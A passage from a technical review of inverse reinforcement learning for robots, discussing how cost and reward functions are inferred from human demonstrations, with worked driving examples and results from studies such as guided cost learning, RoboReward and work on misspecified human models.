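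where Φᵢ lists the demonstration's total for each cost term and Φᵢₛ lists the totals for its s-th variation. This is essentially DriveIRL's formula, with a cost in place of a reward.

The program computes the totals once and then adjusts only the weights, which is an easy optimisation problem. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, by contrast, has to find the best policy for each new set of weights. Mainprice and colleagues modelled the human body with 23 joint angles at 100 moments, and at that size finding the best of all possible movements among obstacles is intractable.

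The saving comes from assuming only that the demonstration is better than similar movements, so the data contain no evidence about very different ones. Suppose a person reaches round the left side of a box because there is a cup of coffee on the right. The similar movements also pass on the left, and none comes near the cup. A term for closeness to the cup is then about the same for all of them, so the program cannot learn its weight. Kalakrishnan and colleagues penalise the absolute size of the weights to discard unnecessary terms, which would set this weight to zero. A planner that later tried the right side would not take closeness to the cup into account.

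The planner can hide this problem. Mainprice and colleagues' planner starts with one movement and improves it by small changes, so if the first movement is on the left of the box, later versions will probably stay there. A planner that searched more widely could do worse with the same cost function.

*Inverse KKT* describes another local method, which checks whether the demonstration meets the mathematical conditions that an optimal movement must satisfy. Any demonstration meets them if the cost is zero everywhere, so the method needs a separate constraint on the weights to exclude that cost.

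Mainprice and colleagues wanted to predict reaching movements when two people share a workspace, not to find the true human cost function. In most cases, the learned cost predicted these movements better than the alternatives they tried. They note that the method reveals only the relative influence of the chosen terms, and that the result is uninformative if the true criterion is not among them. Later experiments with robot arms tested this by deliberately removing features.

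### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the hand-chosen terms of the cost function with a neural network. They had tried to write a cost function for putting a plate in a dish rack, but the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. Their method also had to work without a dynamics model, because the robot would handle objects whose physical properties nobody had measured.

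The program first fits a controller that roughly follows the average demonstration. It then repeats three steps:

1. The robot tries the task with the current controller.
2. The program adjusts the network to make the demonstrations more probable under the maximum-entropy rule, using all the robot's attempts so far to estimate the sum Z.
3. It fits simple linear models of how the arm responded during the latest attempts, and uses them to improve the controller slightly under the new cost.

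The robot's attempts reveal mistakes in the cost function. If the network wrongly assigns a low cost to hovering above the rack, the controller will start to hover, and the next adjustment will raise that cost. A fixed set of variations on the demonstrations might never include hovering.

The program also has to correct for how it obtained its samples. Suppose nine out of ten sampled movements pass high over the table and one passes low, while the demonstrator goes high half the time. If every sample counts equally, a demonstrator with no preference should go high nine times out of ten, so this one seems to prefer going low, by log 9 or about 2.2 points. Dividing each sample's contribution by the probability of drawing it removes the error. Kalakrishnan and colleagues had suggested omitting this correction. In a simple simulation with known behaviour, Finn and colleagues found that a program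 without it reproduced the average movement but greatly overestimated the variation.

They then tested the method on a PR2, a research robot with seven-jointed arms, in two tasks. For the dish task, a person guided the arm through 20 demonstrations at nine positions along the rack, and the robot had to use a tenth position between them. The pouring task had 30 demonstrations, with the target cup in different places. The robot held a cup of 15 almonds, and its score was the percentage that ended up in the target cup.

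The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, was introduced by Boularias and colleagues in 2011 and draws its samples from a fixed distribution. Both methods used the same kind of neural network and similar numbers of samples. The last column shows the results when the program kept the learned cost function and trained a new controller for new positions.

| Task and cost | Relative entropy IRL (%) | Guided cost learning (%) | Guided cost learning, cost reused (%) |
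|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Pouring, neural network | 10 | 84.7 | 34 |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0 | 0 | not reported |

This is good evidence that adapting the samples helped and that the pouring task needed a flexible cost function. It is weaker evidence that the robot needed IRL at all, because Finn and colleagues did not report how well the starting controller, which followed the average demonstration, performed on its own.

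### What the engineers still supplied

Finn and colleagues made many choices that narrowed the set of possible costs, although they describe their method as needing no hand-designed features. For the dish task, they gave the network the positions and velocities of three points on the gripper, measured relative to the target slot, so the inputs already encoded where the plate should go. They also built in the assumption that moving the slot changes nothing else, which probably helps explain why the dish cost worked at new positions.

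In the pouring task, the program had to find the cup from camera images. A separate network had already compressed 3,000 images from the demonstrations into a few visual feature points. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a cost directly from the pixels but found the problem too underdetermined.

The researchers fixed the penalty on motor torque by hand and added two more penalties to the rule for fitting the cost. The first discourages abrupt changes in how fast the cost rises or falls during a movement. Without it, the robot failed at a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole. The second encourages the cost to fall steadily during each demonstration. This suits tasks with a goal to reach, such as putting a plate in a rack, but would make little sense for stirring a pot.

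Like Ng and Russell's preference for a sharp separation, these penalties help select among costs that fit the demonstrations, but they do not determine the cost far from the movements the robot has tried. In the pouring task, the score was 84.7 per cent when the program updated the cost during practice at the new position, and 34 per cent when it reused an old cost. Finn and colleagues concluded that one can keep the learned controller and discard the cost. That is sensible for the pouring task, but it gives up the main advantage IRL is supposed to have over copying. Later adversarial methods were designed to learn rewards that transfer better.

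### Table tennis: comparing stronger and weaker players

In *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) wanted to recover the reward itself to find out what makes a good player's choice of shots effective. They recorded five inexperienced and two skilled players against the same skilled opponent. Only one of the seven beat this opponent, winning 41 of 75 rallies, and they treated that player as the expert.

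The reward was a weighted sum of features that the researchers chose by hand, such as where the ball bounced, its speed and angle, and its distance from the opponent's racket. They left out spin because it was hard to measure, and used rackets that produced little of it.

The researchers also had no model of how an opponent would respond to a new shot, so the program looked for weights that scored the expert's recorded play above a set of alternatives, rather than computing the best policy for each set of weights. The alternatives were the other players' recorded play and a cooperative game by the expert.

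To test the rewards, Muelling and colleagues left out one player at a time from the fitting, then compared that player's shots with rallies of the expert's that they had also held back. The table shows how far each player's average reward fell below the expert's under two of the three fitting methods. These rewards exclude the feature for winning or losing the rally.

| Player | Points won (opponent won 33) | Gap, maximum margin | Gap, relative entropy |
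|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced 1 | 13 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Inexperienced 2 | 17 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Inexperienced 3 | 10 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| Inexperienced 4 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Inexperienced 5 | 17 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Skilled | 20 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Expert, playing cooperatively | – | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The rewards generally distinguished stronger players from weaker ones, and the expert's competitive play from his cooperative play. However, the second inexperienced player's reward score was almost as good as the expert's, even though this player lost 33 to 17. Muelling and colleagues suggest that the player may have chosen good shots but executed them badly, or that the features may have missed something important. Asking the player where they had meant to hit the ball would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

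Both methods favoured wide shots to the opponent's backhand and shots that landed far to the side of his racket. The expert often used the wide backhand shots to draw the opponent over before playing to the other side. The methods differed on some less important features, such as landing the ball near the far end of the table, which one gave a small positive weight and the other a fairly large negative weight. Both methods were applied to the same recordings, so at least one of these weights must have come from the fitting method rather than from the expert's preferences.

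Fitting the reward by contrasting the expert with other players also changes what the weights mean. For example, if every player tries equally hard to avoid the net, avoiding it may get no weight, however much the expert cares about it, because it does not distinguish him from the others. And with only one expert and one opponent, the preference for backhand shots may reflect that opponent's weakness. The study offers some evidence about which shots separated a winner from the losers, but Muelling and colleagues left using the reward on a robot to future work.

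### Pretrained models in place of hand-designed features

Engineers now often use models trained on large collections of images, video and text to supply the structure that Finn and colleagues lacked when they tried to learn from pixels. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learned a reward for a new task from five demonstrations. One pretrained vision model finds the gripper and relevant objects in each new scene, and another tracks points on them in three dimensions. The language model GPT-4.1 divides the task into stages and labels the demonstrations. A language model then writes a short program that scores progress, and an optimiser tunes the numbers in it.

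The robot receives a reward of 1 when a separate classifier detects success, plus potential shaping with the score as the potential. The shaping is the only part of the reward that the program learns from the demonstrations. A poor score should therefore only slow the robot's learning, while the classifier determines the goal. (As in the road example, this holds only if the potential is zero where the task ends.)

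Xu and colleagues tested the reward on a Franka robot arm. They also gave the arm a few demonstrations to start its practice. The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials. ReWiND is an earlier video-based reward model, which they trained on a large robot dataset and the task demonstrations.

| Task and practice time | Success signal only | ReWiND | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box, 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
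| Insert a peg, 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb, 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

They then reused the box reward unchanged. After 30 minutes of new practice, the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with one unfamiliar box, 18 with another, and 15 with the camera turned by about 45 degrees. With ReWiND, the corresponding counts were 0, 0 and 2. The reward therefore transferred well to new boxes and a new camera angle, although every test involved opening a hinged box.

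Two other recent methods use different representations. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) predicts how points on an object would move in a video of a person doing the task, and rewards the robot for producing similar motion. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) tries to remove irrelevant visual changes from the representation, because they may otherwise affect a reward learned from video.

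### Which assumptions moved

| Choice | Kalakrishnan and colleagues, 2013 | Finn and colleagues, 2016 | Xu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward can depend on | Terms chosen by engineers | Gripper position and motion, plus visual features for pouring | Points on objects, found and tracked by pretrained models |
| Form of the reward | Weighted sum | Neural network with two extra penalties | Program written by a language model |
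| Source of the goal | Demonstrations | Demonstrations, plus the target slot for the dish | Separate success signal |

The pretrained models took over many decisions about which objects matter, how to describe their positions and what order the steps should come in. These decisions can still be wrong. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1's stage labels with human ones, the reward's rank correlation with the simulator's own reward rose from 0.57 to 0.68 on attempts from new starting positions.

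Engineers still decided what a good score should look like. Xu and colleagues' program searches for a score that matches the stage labels and rises over time, a rule similar to Finn and colleagues' assumption of steady progress. The rule does not refer to the demonstrator's preferences, so a careful person and a careless one who go through the same stages could produce the same reward. The method therefore learns to recognise progress on a task rather than to infer what a particular person wants.

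### Testing the reward apart from the robot's success

Xu and colleagues also tested how well their reward ranked a mixture of successful, partly successful and random attempts in simulation. Its rank correlation with the simulator's reward was 0.80, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative. They then replaced the written program with a neural network that had the same inputs and fitting rule. Although the network tracked progress in successful attempts slightly better, with a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.97, it ranked the mixed attempts worse, with a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.80.

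In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on a larger scale. Their models take a video of a robot and its instruction, and score the final result from 1 to 5. Most public robot videos show successes, so the team created failures by pairing a video with an instruction it did not fulfil or by cutting it off before the robot had finished. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. Zhou and Li's simulated agent had a similar problem after learning only from safe trips.

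They compared 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes whose scores people had checked. Their larger model did best, with an average error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.91 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. They then used both models to provide rewards for a robot arm learning two new tasks. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey (%) | Open a drawer (%) |
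|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50 | 80 |
| Person judging each attempt | 75 | 90 |

The more accurate reward model also produced the better robot. With 20 trials per task, the model's remaining gap to the human judge could be due to chance, but its lead over Gemini on the toy task probably isn't. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the robot trained with it.

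These tests check the reward more directly than task success does, but they compare it with a simulator's reward or with human scores for completing an instruction, not with the reward of the person who gave the demonstrations. Lee and colleagues' scores also depend only on the final state, so a robot that slammed a plate into the correct slot without breaking it could get the top score, even though Finn and colleagues used demonstrations partly to teach their robot to be gentle.

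## Controlled experiments on features and the form of the reward

When a reward leaves out something the demonstrator cares about, such as gentleness, the program may instead give weight to another feature that happens to accompany it. This error can go unnoticed until conditions change.

### The cost of a missing feature

Suppose that, for one driver, an unlit road is as bad as 3 extra minutes of driving and each turn is as bad as an extra half minute. She takes a 12-minute lit route with no turns over a 10-minute unlit route with two turns, because the first is equivalent to 12 minutes and the second to 10 + 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 14 minutes.

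An engineer whose model contains only minutes and turns has to explain this choice by the turns. Two turns must count as at least 2 minutes, so each counts as at least 1, twice the true value. Now suppose the driver chooses between two lit routes, one that takes 11.5 minutes with no turns and one that takes 10 minutes with two turns. In the model, the route with turns counts as at least 12 minutes, so the engineer predicts that she will avoid it. She takes it, because for her it counts as 11.

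The mistake can't be detected while turns and darkness always occur together. If every recorded choice is between a lit route with no turns and an unlit route with two, a penalty of 2 minutes per turn predicts all of them correctly, because 2 × 2 = 3 + 2 × 0.5. The predictions would fail only when the city put up street lights, even though the driver's preferences had not changed.

### Noticing that no weights fit

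Once the driver has made both trips, the engineer has a clue, because no single cost per turn, c, is consistent with both. The first trip requires c to be at least 1. The second requires 10 + 2c ≤ 11.5, so c is at most 0.75.

A program that expects noisy choices will find a compromise anyway. Suppose it gives each choice the probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × advantage))

where the advantage is how many minutes better the chosen route is under the model, and β measures how reliably the driver picks the better route. Say that she makes each trip 20 times and always chooses the same way. With β fixed at 10, the most likely value of c is 0.875. A program that starts with no view about c ends up 95 per cent sure that it lies between about 0.82 and 0.93, which excludes the true value of 0.5. More trips of the same two kinds would only make it more confident.

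In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues address this kind of overconfidence. They point out that tracking uncertainty is not enough, because the program only compares its hypotheses with each other and never tests whether any of them is correct. Their robot also estimates how well its best hypothesis explains what the person did, and uses this estimate to decide how to respond.

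In the driving example, this means estimating β along with c. With β at 10, even the best c gives each of the driver's actual choices a probability of only 8 per cent. The best-fitting β is zero, which gives each choice a probability of 50 per cent. The model therefore predicts her choices no better than a coin toss, and the program should not rely on any value of c.

Bobu and colleagues applied their method to a robot arm with seven joints, using both demonstrations and physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. A robot can easily misread a correction if it lacks the relevant feature. Without a feature for the distance to a laptop, for instance, it might interpret a push away from the laptop as a request to stay nearer the edge of the table. If the robot can detect that its features explain the push poorly, it can give the push less weight.

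A low β can also mean that the person is careless, which calls for a different remedy. Repeated trips help distinguish carelessness from a missing feature. A driver who chose at random would split about evenly on each trip, whereas this driver never varies, so the engineer should look for a missing feature. But the method cannot detect the problem from the first kind of trip alone, because any c above 1 fits that trip well.

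### When a flexible reward helps

A neural network can represent much more than a weighted sum, but in this case it would hide the problem instead of fixing it. A network that takes minutes and turns as inputs can fit both trips by giving the lowest cost to 12 minutes with no turns, a higher cost to 10 minutes with two turns, and the highest to 11.5 minutes with no turns. The driver then appears to prefer a 12-minute drive to an 11.5-minute drive with the same number of turns. This is absurd, but the network fits her choices perfectly, so measuring the fit would not reveal the error. If the engineer requires the cost to rise with travel time, the contradiction reappears.

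A more flexible reward function does help when the features are right but the engineer has combined them wrongly. Suppose another driver dislikes a turn on a lit road as much as an extra half minute of driving, and a turn on an unlit road as much as 2 extra minutes. A weighted sum of minutes, turns and darkness has only one weight for turns, so it must be wrong about at least one kind of road. A network with the same three inputs can learn both values if the recordings include turns on both kinds of road. The engineer could also add a feature that counts turns on unlit roads, but would have to think of it first.

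If all the recorded turns were on lit roads, both drivers would behave identically in the data. The linear reward would set the penalty for a turn in the dark at half a minute, which is right for the first driver and wrong for the second. The network could set it at 50 minutes, or treat the turn as a benefit, and still fit every trip. The linear form removes this ambiguity by making an assumption that may be false.

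Some experiments with a known true reward show the advantage of restricting the reward's form. In the simulated investment problem described earlier, the reward could be identified exactly when it was limited to three correct features, but not when it was unrestricted. Xu and colleagues' short written program agreed better with the simulator's reward on mixed attempts than a neural network with the same inputs did. In *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Vroman (2014) reports quickly identifying unknown rewards from optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, assuming the reward is linear in known features. She then extends the method to more general functions of those features. Among the robot-arm trials, the best evidence for a flexible reward is Finn and colleagues' pouring task, in which only the network with hidden layers succeeded, but the true reward was unknown.

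*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) tried a form between these extremes. A reward tree applies a series of simple tests to the features, such as whether one aircraft is within a certain distance of another, and assigns a fixed reward to each final branch. The trees had about 20 final branches, few enough for a person to read. Bewley and colleagues learned them from preferences between pairs of trajectories rather than from demonstrations, and found them broadly competitive with neural networks in three simulated aircraft-handling tasks.

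They also compared two rules for growing the trees. Under the original rule, the program chose each new question to make the estimated rewards within a branch more similar. Under the new one, it chose the question that most reduced the number of wrongly predicted preferences, which worked better on most measures. After growing a tree, the program removes questions that contribute too little, partly because Tien and colleagues found in 2022 that more flexible models are more prone to causal confusion, in which the learned reward depends on something that merely accompanies what people want. The driver's turns are an example, although a linear reward makes the same mistake in her case.

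A readable tree could make such mistakes easier to find, though it would not prevent them. For example, an engineer who read that 12 minutes was better than 11.5 would know that something was missing.

### Features and algorithms for robots in crowds

Choosing the right features is harder for a robot that moves among people, because much depends on whether they feel comfortable. *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024) observes that IRL with predefined features moves the engineer's assumptions from the reward to the features. For example, *Learning Human-Aware Path Planning with Fully Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes a set of five features. Two are the distances to the goal and to the nearest obstacle. The other three are smooth bumps placed in front of, behind and beside each person, which measure how far the robot intrudes on that person's space. IRL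 learns a weight for each bump, but an engineer has already chosen its shape. If people dislike a robot crossing 3 metres in front of them, but the front bump has fallen to zero at that distance, no weight can represent that dislike.

Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, noted that researchers usually chose such features without comparing the alternatives. They built software to compare them, ran two IRL algorithms with several feature sets in large-scale crowd simulations, and scored the results on objective and subjective measures. Both are useful because a robot can take an efficient path without hitting anyone and still alarm the people it passes.

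*Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) summarises one result of this work, which is that learned weights did better than hand-tuned ones on features that included the motion of nearby pedestrians. This supports fitting the weights from data, but it does not show whether the features or the algorithm matter more.

The field trials suggest that the features and the form of the reward often matter more, at least when the measure is agreement with human routes. Crusher's overhead map gained more from the original terrain features than from better weights. On Google Maps, the form of the reward mattered more than the choice among noisy behavioural models, although maximum margin planning did clearly worse than any of them. Removing a single feature from DriveIRL also greatly changed its collision rate.

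*Learning Human-Aware Path Planning with Fully Convolutional Networks* compares a neural network with two linear IRL methods on the same demonstrations. The network receives raw laser data and an image of where people are, while the linear methods receive the five features, so a difference in their results could come from the inputs or from the form of the reward. Comparing the two linear methods with each other is a fairer test of the fitting rule because they share their features and type of planner.

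### Penalties and prohibitions

Some preferences may be strict rules rather than weights. The driver who avoided the unlit road might always refuse to use unlit roads, and her first trip fits this rule as well as it fits a 3-minute penalty. The rule and the penalty predict different choices when the only lit route is very long.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a simple reward is already known, such as keeping the path short, and look for prohibitions that explain the rest of the behaviour. Their program first calculates how a noisily optimal demonstrator would behave with no prohibitions. It then adds the prohibition that rules out the largest share of this expected behaviour without ruling out any demonstration. If a prohibition removes routes that together had 80 per cent of the probability, each remaining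 route, including those demonstrated, becomes five times as likely. The program repeats this step until the improvement in fit falls below a threshold.

The threshold prevents another trivial solution, in which the program adds prohibitions until it has forbidden everything that nobody demonstrated. This solution would fit the data best, and it resembles the reward that gives a point for whatever the driver did.

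Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid with known prohibitions. From 100 demonstrations, the program found several true prohibitions but missed others, such as a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The route ran from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, so that move would have been rare even without the ban. Missing the ban is harmless for this route, but could matter on the way to a goal in the top-left corner. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the program matched the observed behaviour closely but inferred many false prohibitions, so a good fit was poor evidence that it had found the right ones.

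They also analysed how 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, using data from other researchers. They fitted the reward to walks without the obstacle, then inferred prohibitions from walks with it. The program detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor, although it marked only some of the cells that the obstacle covered and also marked three cells outside it. This is a rare case in which researchers could check an inference about real people against a known answer. It helped that the obstacle was a physical object that everyone avoided. A single demonstration that breaks a prohibition stops the program from finding it, so if a driver who almost always avoids unlit roads took one once, the program would miss the rule.

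### Indifference or inattention

A feature on the engineer's list can still receive the wrong weight if the demonstrator neglected it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The laptop may not matter, or the person may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

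They extend the maximum-entropy rule by giving each feature its own level of attention. The probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to

exp(β₁w₁f₁(τ) + β₂w₂f₂(τ) + … + βₖwₖfₖ(τ))

where wᵢ is how much the demonstrator cares about feature i and βᵢ is how much attention it gets. Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects behaviour, so a weight of 2 with half the attention looks the same as a weight of 1 with full attention. If a feature gets no attention, every weight fits equally well. More demonstrations given in the same way would not help.

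Neglected features can be detected because they tend to vary more from one demonstration to the next. To estimate how much variation is normal, the program simulates demonstrators who pursue a feature and others who ignore it. Suppose the distance to the laptop typically varies by 5 centimetres in the first group and by 20 in the second. If it varies by 18 centimetres across a person's ten demonstrations, that person was almost certainly not controlling it. The program makes this comparison for every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set.

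The variation cannot show why the person neglected the feature, so a language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then tells the person which of the remaining features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When it refits the reward, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the flagged features and on the old ones for the rest.

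Distinguishing indifference from inattention thus depends partly on the language model's estimate of what people usually want. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, this estimate comes from outside the demonstrations. It seems reliable for apples and laptops, but less so for someone with unusual preferences. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters, which would be more direct.

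They tested the method with simulated demonstrators who ignored one or two of four features in their first ten demonstrations. They scored each learned reward by using it to pick the best 20 trajectories from a test set and evaluating those under the true reward. Requests about the flagged features recovered the true reward faster than requests about randomly chosen ones, but the benefit depended on which feature the demonstrators had ignored. When it was height above the table, the learned reward did well from the start, probably because movements that were good in the other three respects also tended to stay low.

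Twelve people then taught a real robot arm in three ways. Each time, the robot asked for three more demonstrations, either without giving guidance, after showing what it had learned so far, or after naming the neglected feature. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the score, as a share of the range of true rewards in the test set.

| What the robot did before asking | Change, all features treated alike | Change, named feature emphasised |
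|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | – |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | – |
| Named the neglected feature | −0.017 | +0.021 |

Naming the feature produced the only improvement, a small one. The first column shows that the explanation alone was not enough, because the program also had to assume that people had concentrated on the named feature. When Merker and colleagues made the same assumption about the other two sets of demonstrations, the differences between the three were no longer statistically significant.

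The explanation changed how people taught. They varied more on the features it left out, and most reported emphasising the one it named. After watching the robot's current behaviour, by contrast, they often misidentified what it had failed to learn. The explanation in this study always named the right feature, so the result does not show how well the detection method works on human demonstrations.

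### Asking people to compare movements

Requesting more demonstrations relies on someone who has already struggled to show the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead has the robot present two movements and ask which one the person prefers. The same diagnosis determines the robot's prior, which keeps what the demonstrations implied about well-demonstrated features, discards what they implied about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The robot then picks the pair of movements whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. These movements tend to differ in the neglected features, because the robot is most uncertain about those.

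In simulation, they compared their method with a standard one that starts from everything the demonstrations imply. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, their method's average score was 13.0 per cent higher after five questions and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features scored between the two methods, which suggests that much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected ones. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the robot discards good evidence and starts out worse.

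The robot can also tell the person to consider only the neglected features when answering. This helped at first, but with one neglected feature the simulated scores later declined. The driving example shows why. If the driver compares a 10-minute unlit route with a 12-minute lit one on lighting alone, she will choose the lit route, and she would still choose it if it took 20 minutes. The robot can learn from her answers that she prefers lit roads, but not that she would drive at most 3 extra minutes to use one, because she ignored travel time.

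In a study with 12 people, correcting the robot's starting beliefs and naming the neglected feature each significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and doing both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, a trade-off that such answers leave out. As in the study with demonstrations, the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features.

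The researchers also told participants in both studies what the robot should care about, and scored the learned rewards against a true reward that they had chosen themselves. This made accuracy measurable, but it also meant that participants were supposed to value every feature they neglected, so neither study included a person who really did not mind how close the cup came to the laptop.

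## Controlled experiments on dynamics and demonstrators

An engineer with the right features can still infer the wrong reward by misjudging what the demonstrator's actions do or how the demonstrator chooses them. Proofs show that even a small mistake of either kind can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Experiments with simulated demonstrators, whose true rewards the researchers know, give a better idea of how much such mistakes usually matter.

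### An expert in a noisier world

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner whose environment has different dynamics from the expert's, as when a person demonstrates in one car and the program drives another. The learner sees only how often the expert visits each state. It uses a form of maximum-entropy IRL to find a reward whose noisily optimal policy, in the learner's environment, visits each state as often as the expert did.

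In a driving version of their simplest example, the expert always tries to stay on an icy road but slides into a ditch on 10 per cent of trips. The learner's road is dry, so it never needs to enter the ditch, but to match the expert it has to drive into the ditch on purpose on 10 per cent of trips. If every moment on the road gives a reward of 1 and every moment in the ditch gives −1, the learner averages 0.8 instead of 1.

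The inferred reward is less wrong than the driving. To explain a 9-to-1 split, the program infers that staying on the road is worth log 9, or about 2.2 points, more than entering the ditch. A planner that maximised this reward would always stay on the road. But if the expert slid into the ditch on 60 per cent of trips, the program would infer that the ditch was better, and the planner would always drive into it.

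Viano and colleagues proved that the mismatch costs the learner at most

γRd / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward in absolute value and d is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probabilities of what happens next, added up over the possible outcomes. In the icy example d is 0.2, because the chance of staying on the road differs by 0.1 and so does the chance of entering the ditch. With γ = 0.99, the learner loses about 20 points, while the bound allows 1,980. Even a learner that always drove into the ditch would lose only 198. The bound does prove that a small enough mismatch is harmless, but here it says nothing useful about a mismatch of 0.2.

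The robust method adds an imaginary opponent that takes over the learner's controls some of the time and takes the worst possible action. If the opponent takes over 10 per cent of the time, it accounts for all the slides into the ditch, while the learner always tries to stay on the road, and the loss disappears. The engineer has to choose how often the opponent takes over, which requires a rough idea of how different the two environments are.

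They tested both methods on five kinds of grid, where moves sent the agent to a random cell up to 20 per cent of the time in the expert's world and up to 10 per cent in the learner's. When the expert's world was noisier, the ordinary method's performance fell roughly in proportion to the mismatch, while the robust method stayed close to a planner that knew the true reward. When the expert's world was less noisy, the ordinary method did well, and the robust one was sometimes slightly worse because it was too cautious. This fits the icy example, since an expert with better control than the learner has fewer accidents for the learner to copy.

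These tests measured how well the learner performed under the true reward, and not how far the inferred reward was from it.

### Estimating what the demonstrator believes

Demonstrators may also misunderstand how their environment behaves. A person who underestimates inertia will brake too late, and a program that assumes the person's beliefs are correct may infer that they like stopping close to obstacles. In 2018, Reddy and colleagues addressed this problem by estimating the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan report that this made the learned reward more accurate.

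In the earlier lane-keeping example, the controller's gain gives one equation with two unknowns, the believed response b and the cost ratio q/r, so estimating both takes extra information. An engineer who could watch the same controller on a task with a known cost ratio could work out b first and then use it on other tasks. The estimate will never be exact, so Viano and colleagues suggest combining this approach with their robust method.

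### How a tiny error in the human model can mislead

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. They measured the model's error by its *divergence* from the person's behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of the person's action to the probability the model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two agree.

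Their first answer is that a nearly correct model of a demonstrator can still lead to a badly wrong inference about what she wants. Suppose a driver likes to go slowly, but her single most likely speed is 97.3 kilometres per hour. The peak at that speed is so narrow that she drives at it only once in a million trips. A model that leaves out this quirk is almost exactly right about her behaviour. But if the only recording happens to show her at 97.3, an engineer using that model will infer that she likes to drive fast.

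Hong and colleagues proved that such a demonstrator exists for any recording and any assumed model, as long as the actions are continuous. The divergence can be arbitrarily small in every state while the squared error in the reward parameters exceeds half its maximum. However, the construction puts the quirks at exactly the recorded actions, and the demonstrator would hardly ever choose anything similar. A real recording of this driver would consist almost entirely of slow trips.

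### A condition that keeps the error small

The second theorem averages over the recordings a demonstrator would actually produce. Under a condition on both the true behaviour and the model, it gives

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how sharply the probabilities of actions respond to the parameters. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2.

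The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as a parameter changes. An action may become more likely and then less likely as the parameter rises, but not the other way round. Hong and colleagues consider this natural for many people, but give a small grid where it fails because moving up is the best choice when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

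The condition also excludes ambiguity, because if the behaviour does not depend on some parameter, c is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues also assume that the demonstrations determine the reward exactly. Their result is therefore compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems about wrong discount factors and dynamics, which rely on that ambiguity.

They also bound the divergence when a demonstrator misjudges the dynamics. In their grid experiment, which had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound is 75,000 times the error in the dynamics. It guarantees that the divergence goes to zero as that error does, but evidence that errors are small in practice has to come from the experiments.

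### Tests with simulated and human pilots

In the grids, an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. The program was given everything except the value of the goal. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the 30 per cent chance that a move would not go as intended, and others were too short-sighted. The error in the inferred value rose smoothly with the divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

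Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. They also recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them as a group. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Someone who assumed they were skilled would therefore infer the wrong position for the pad.

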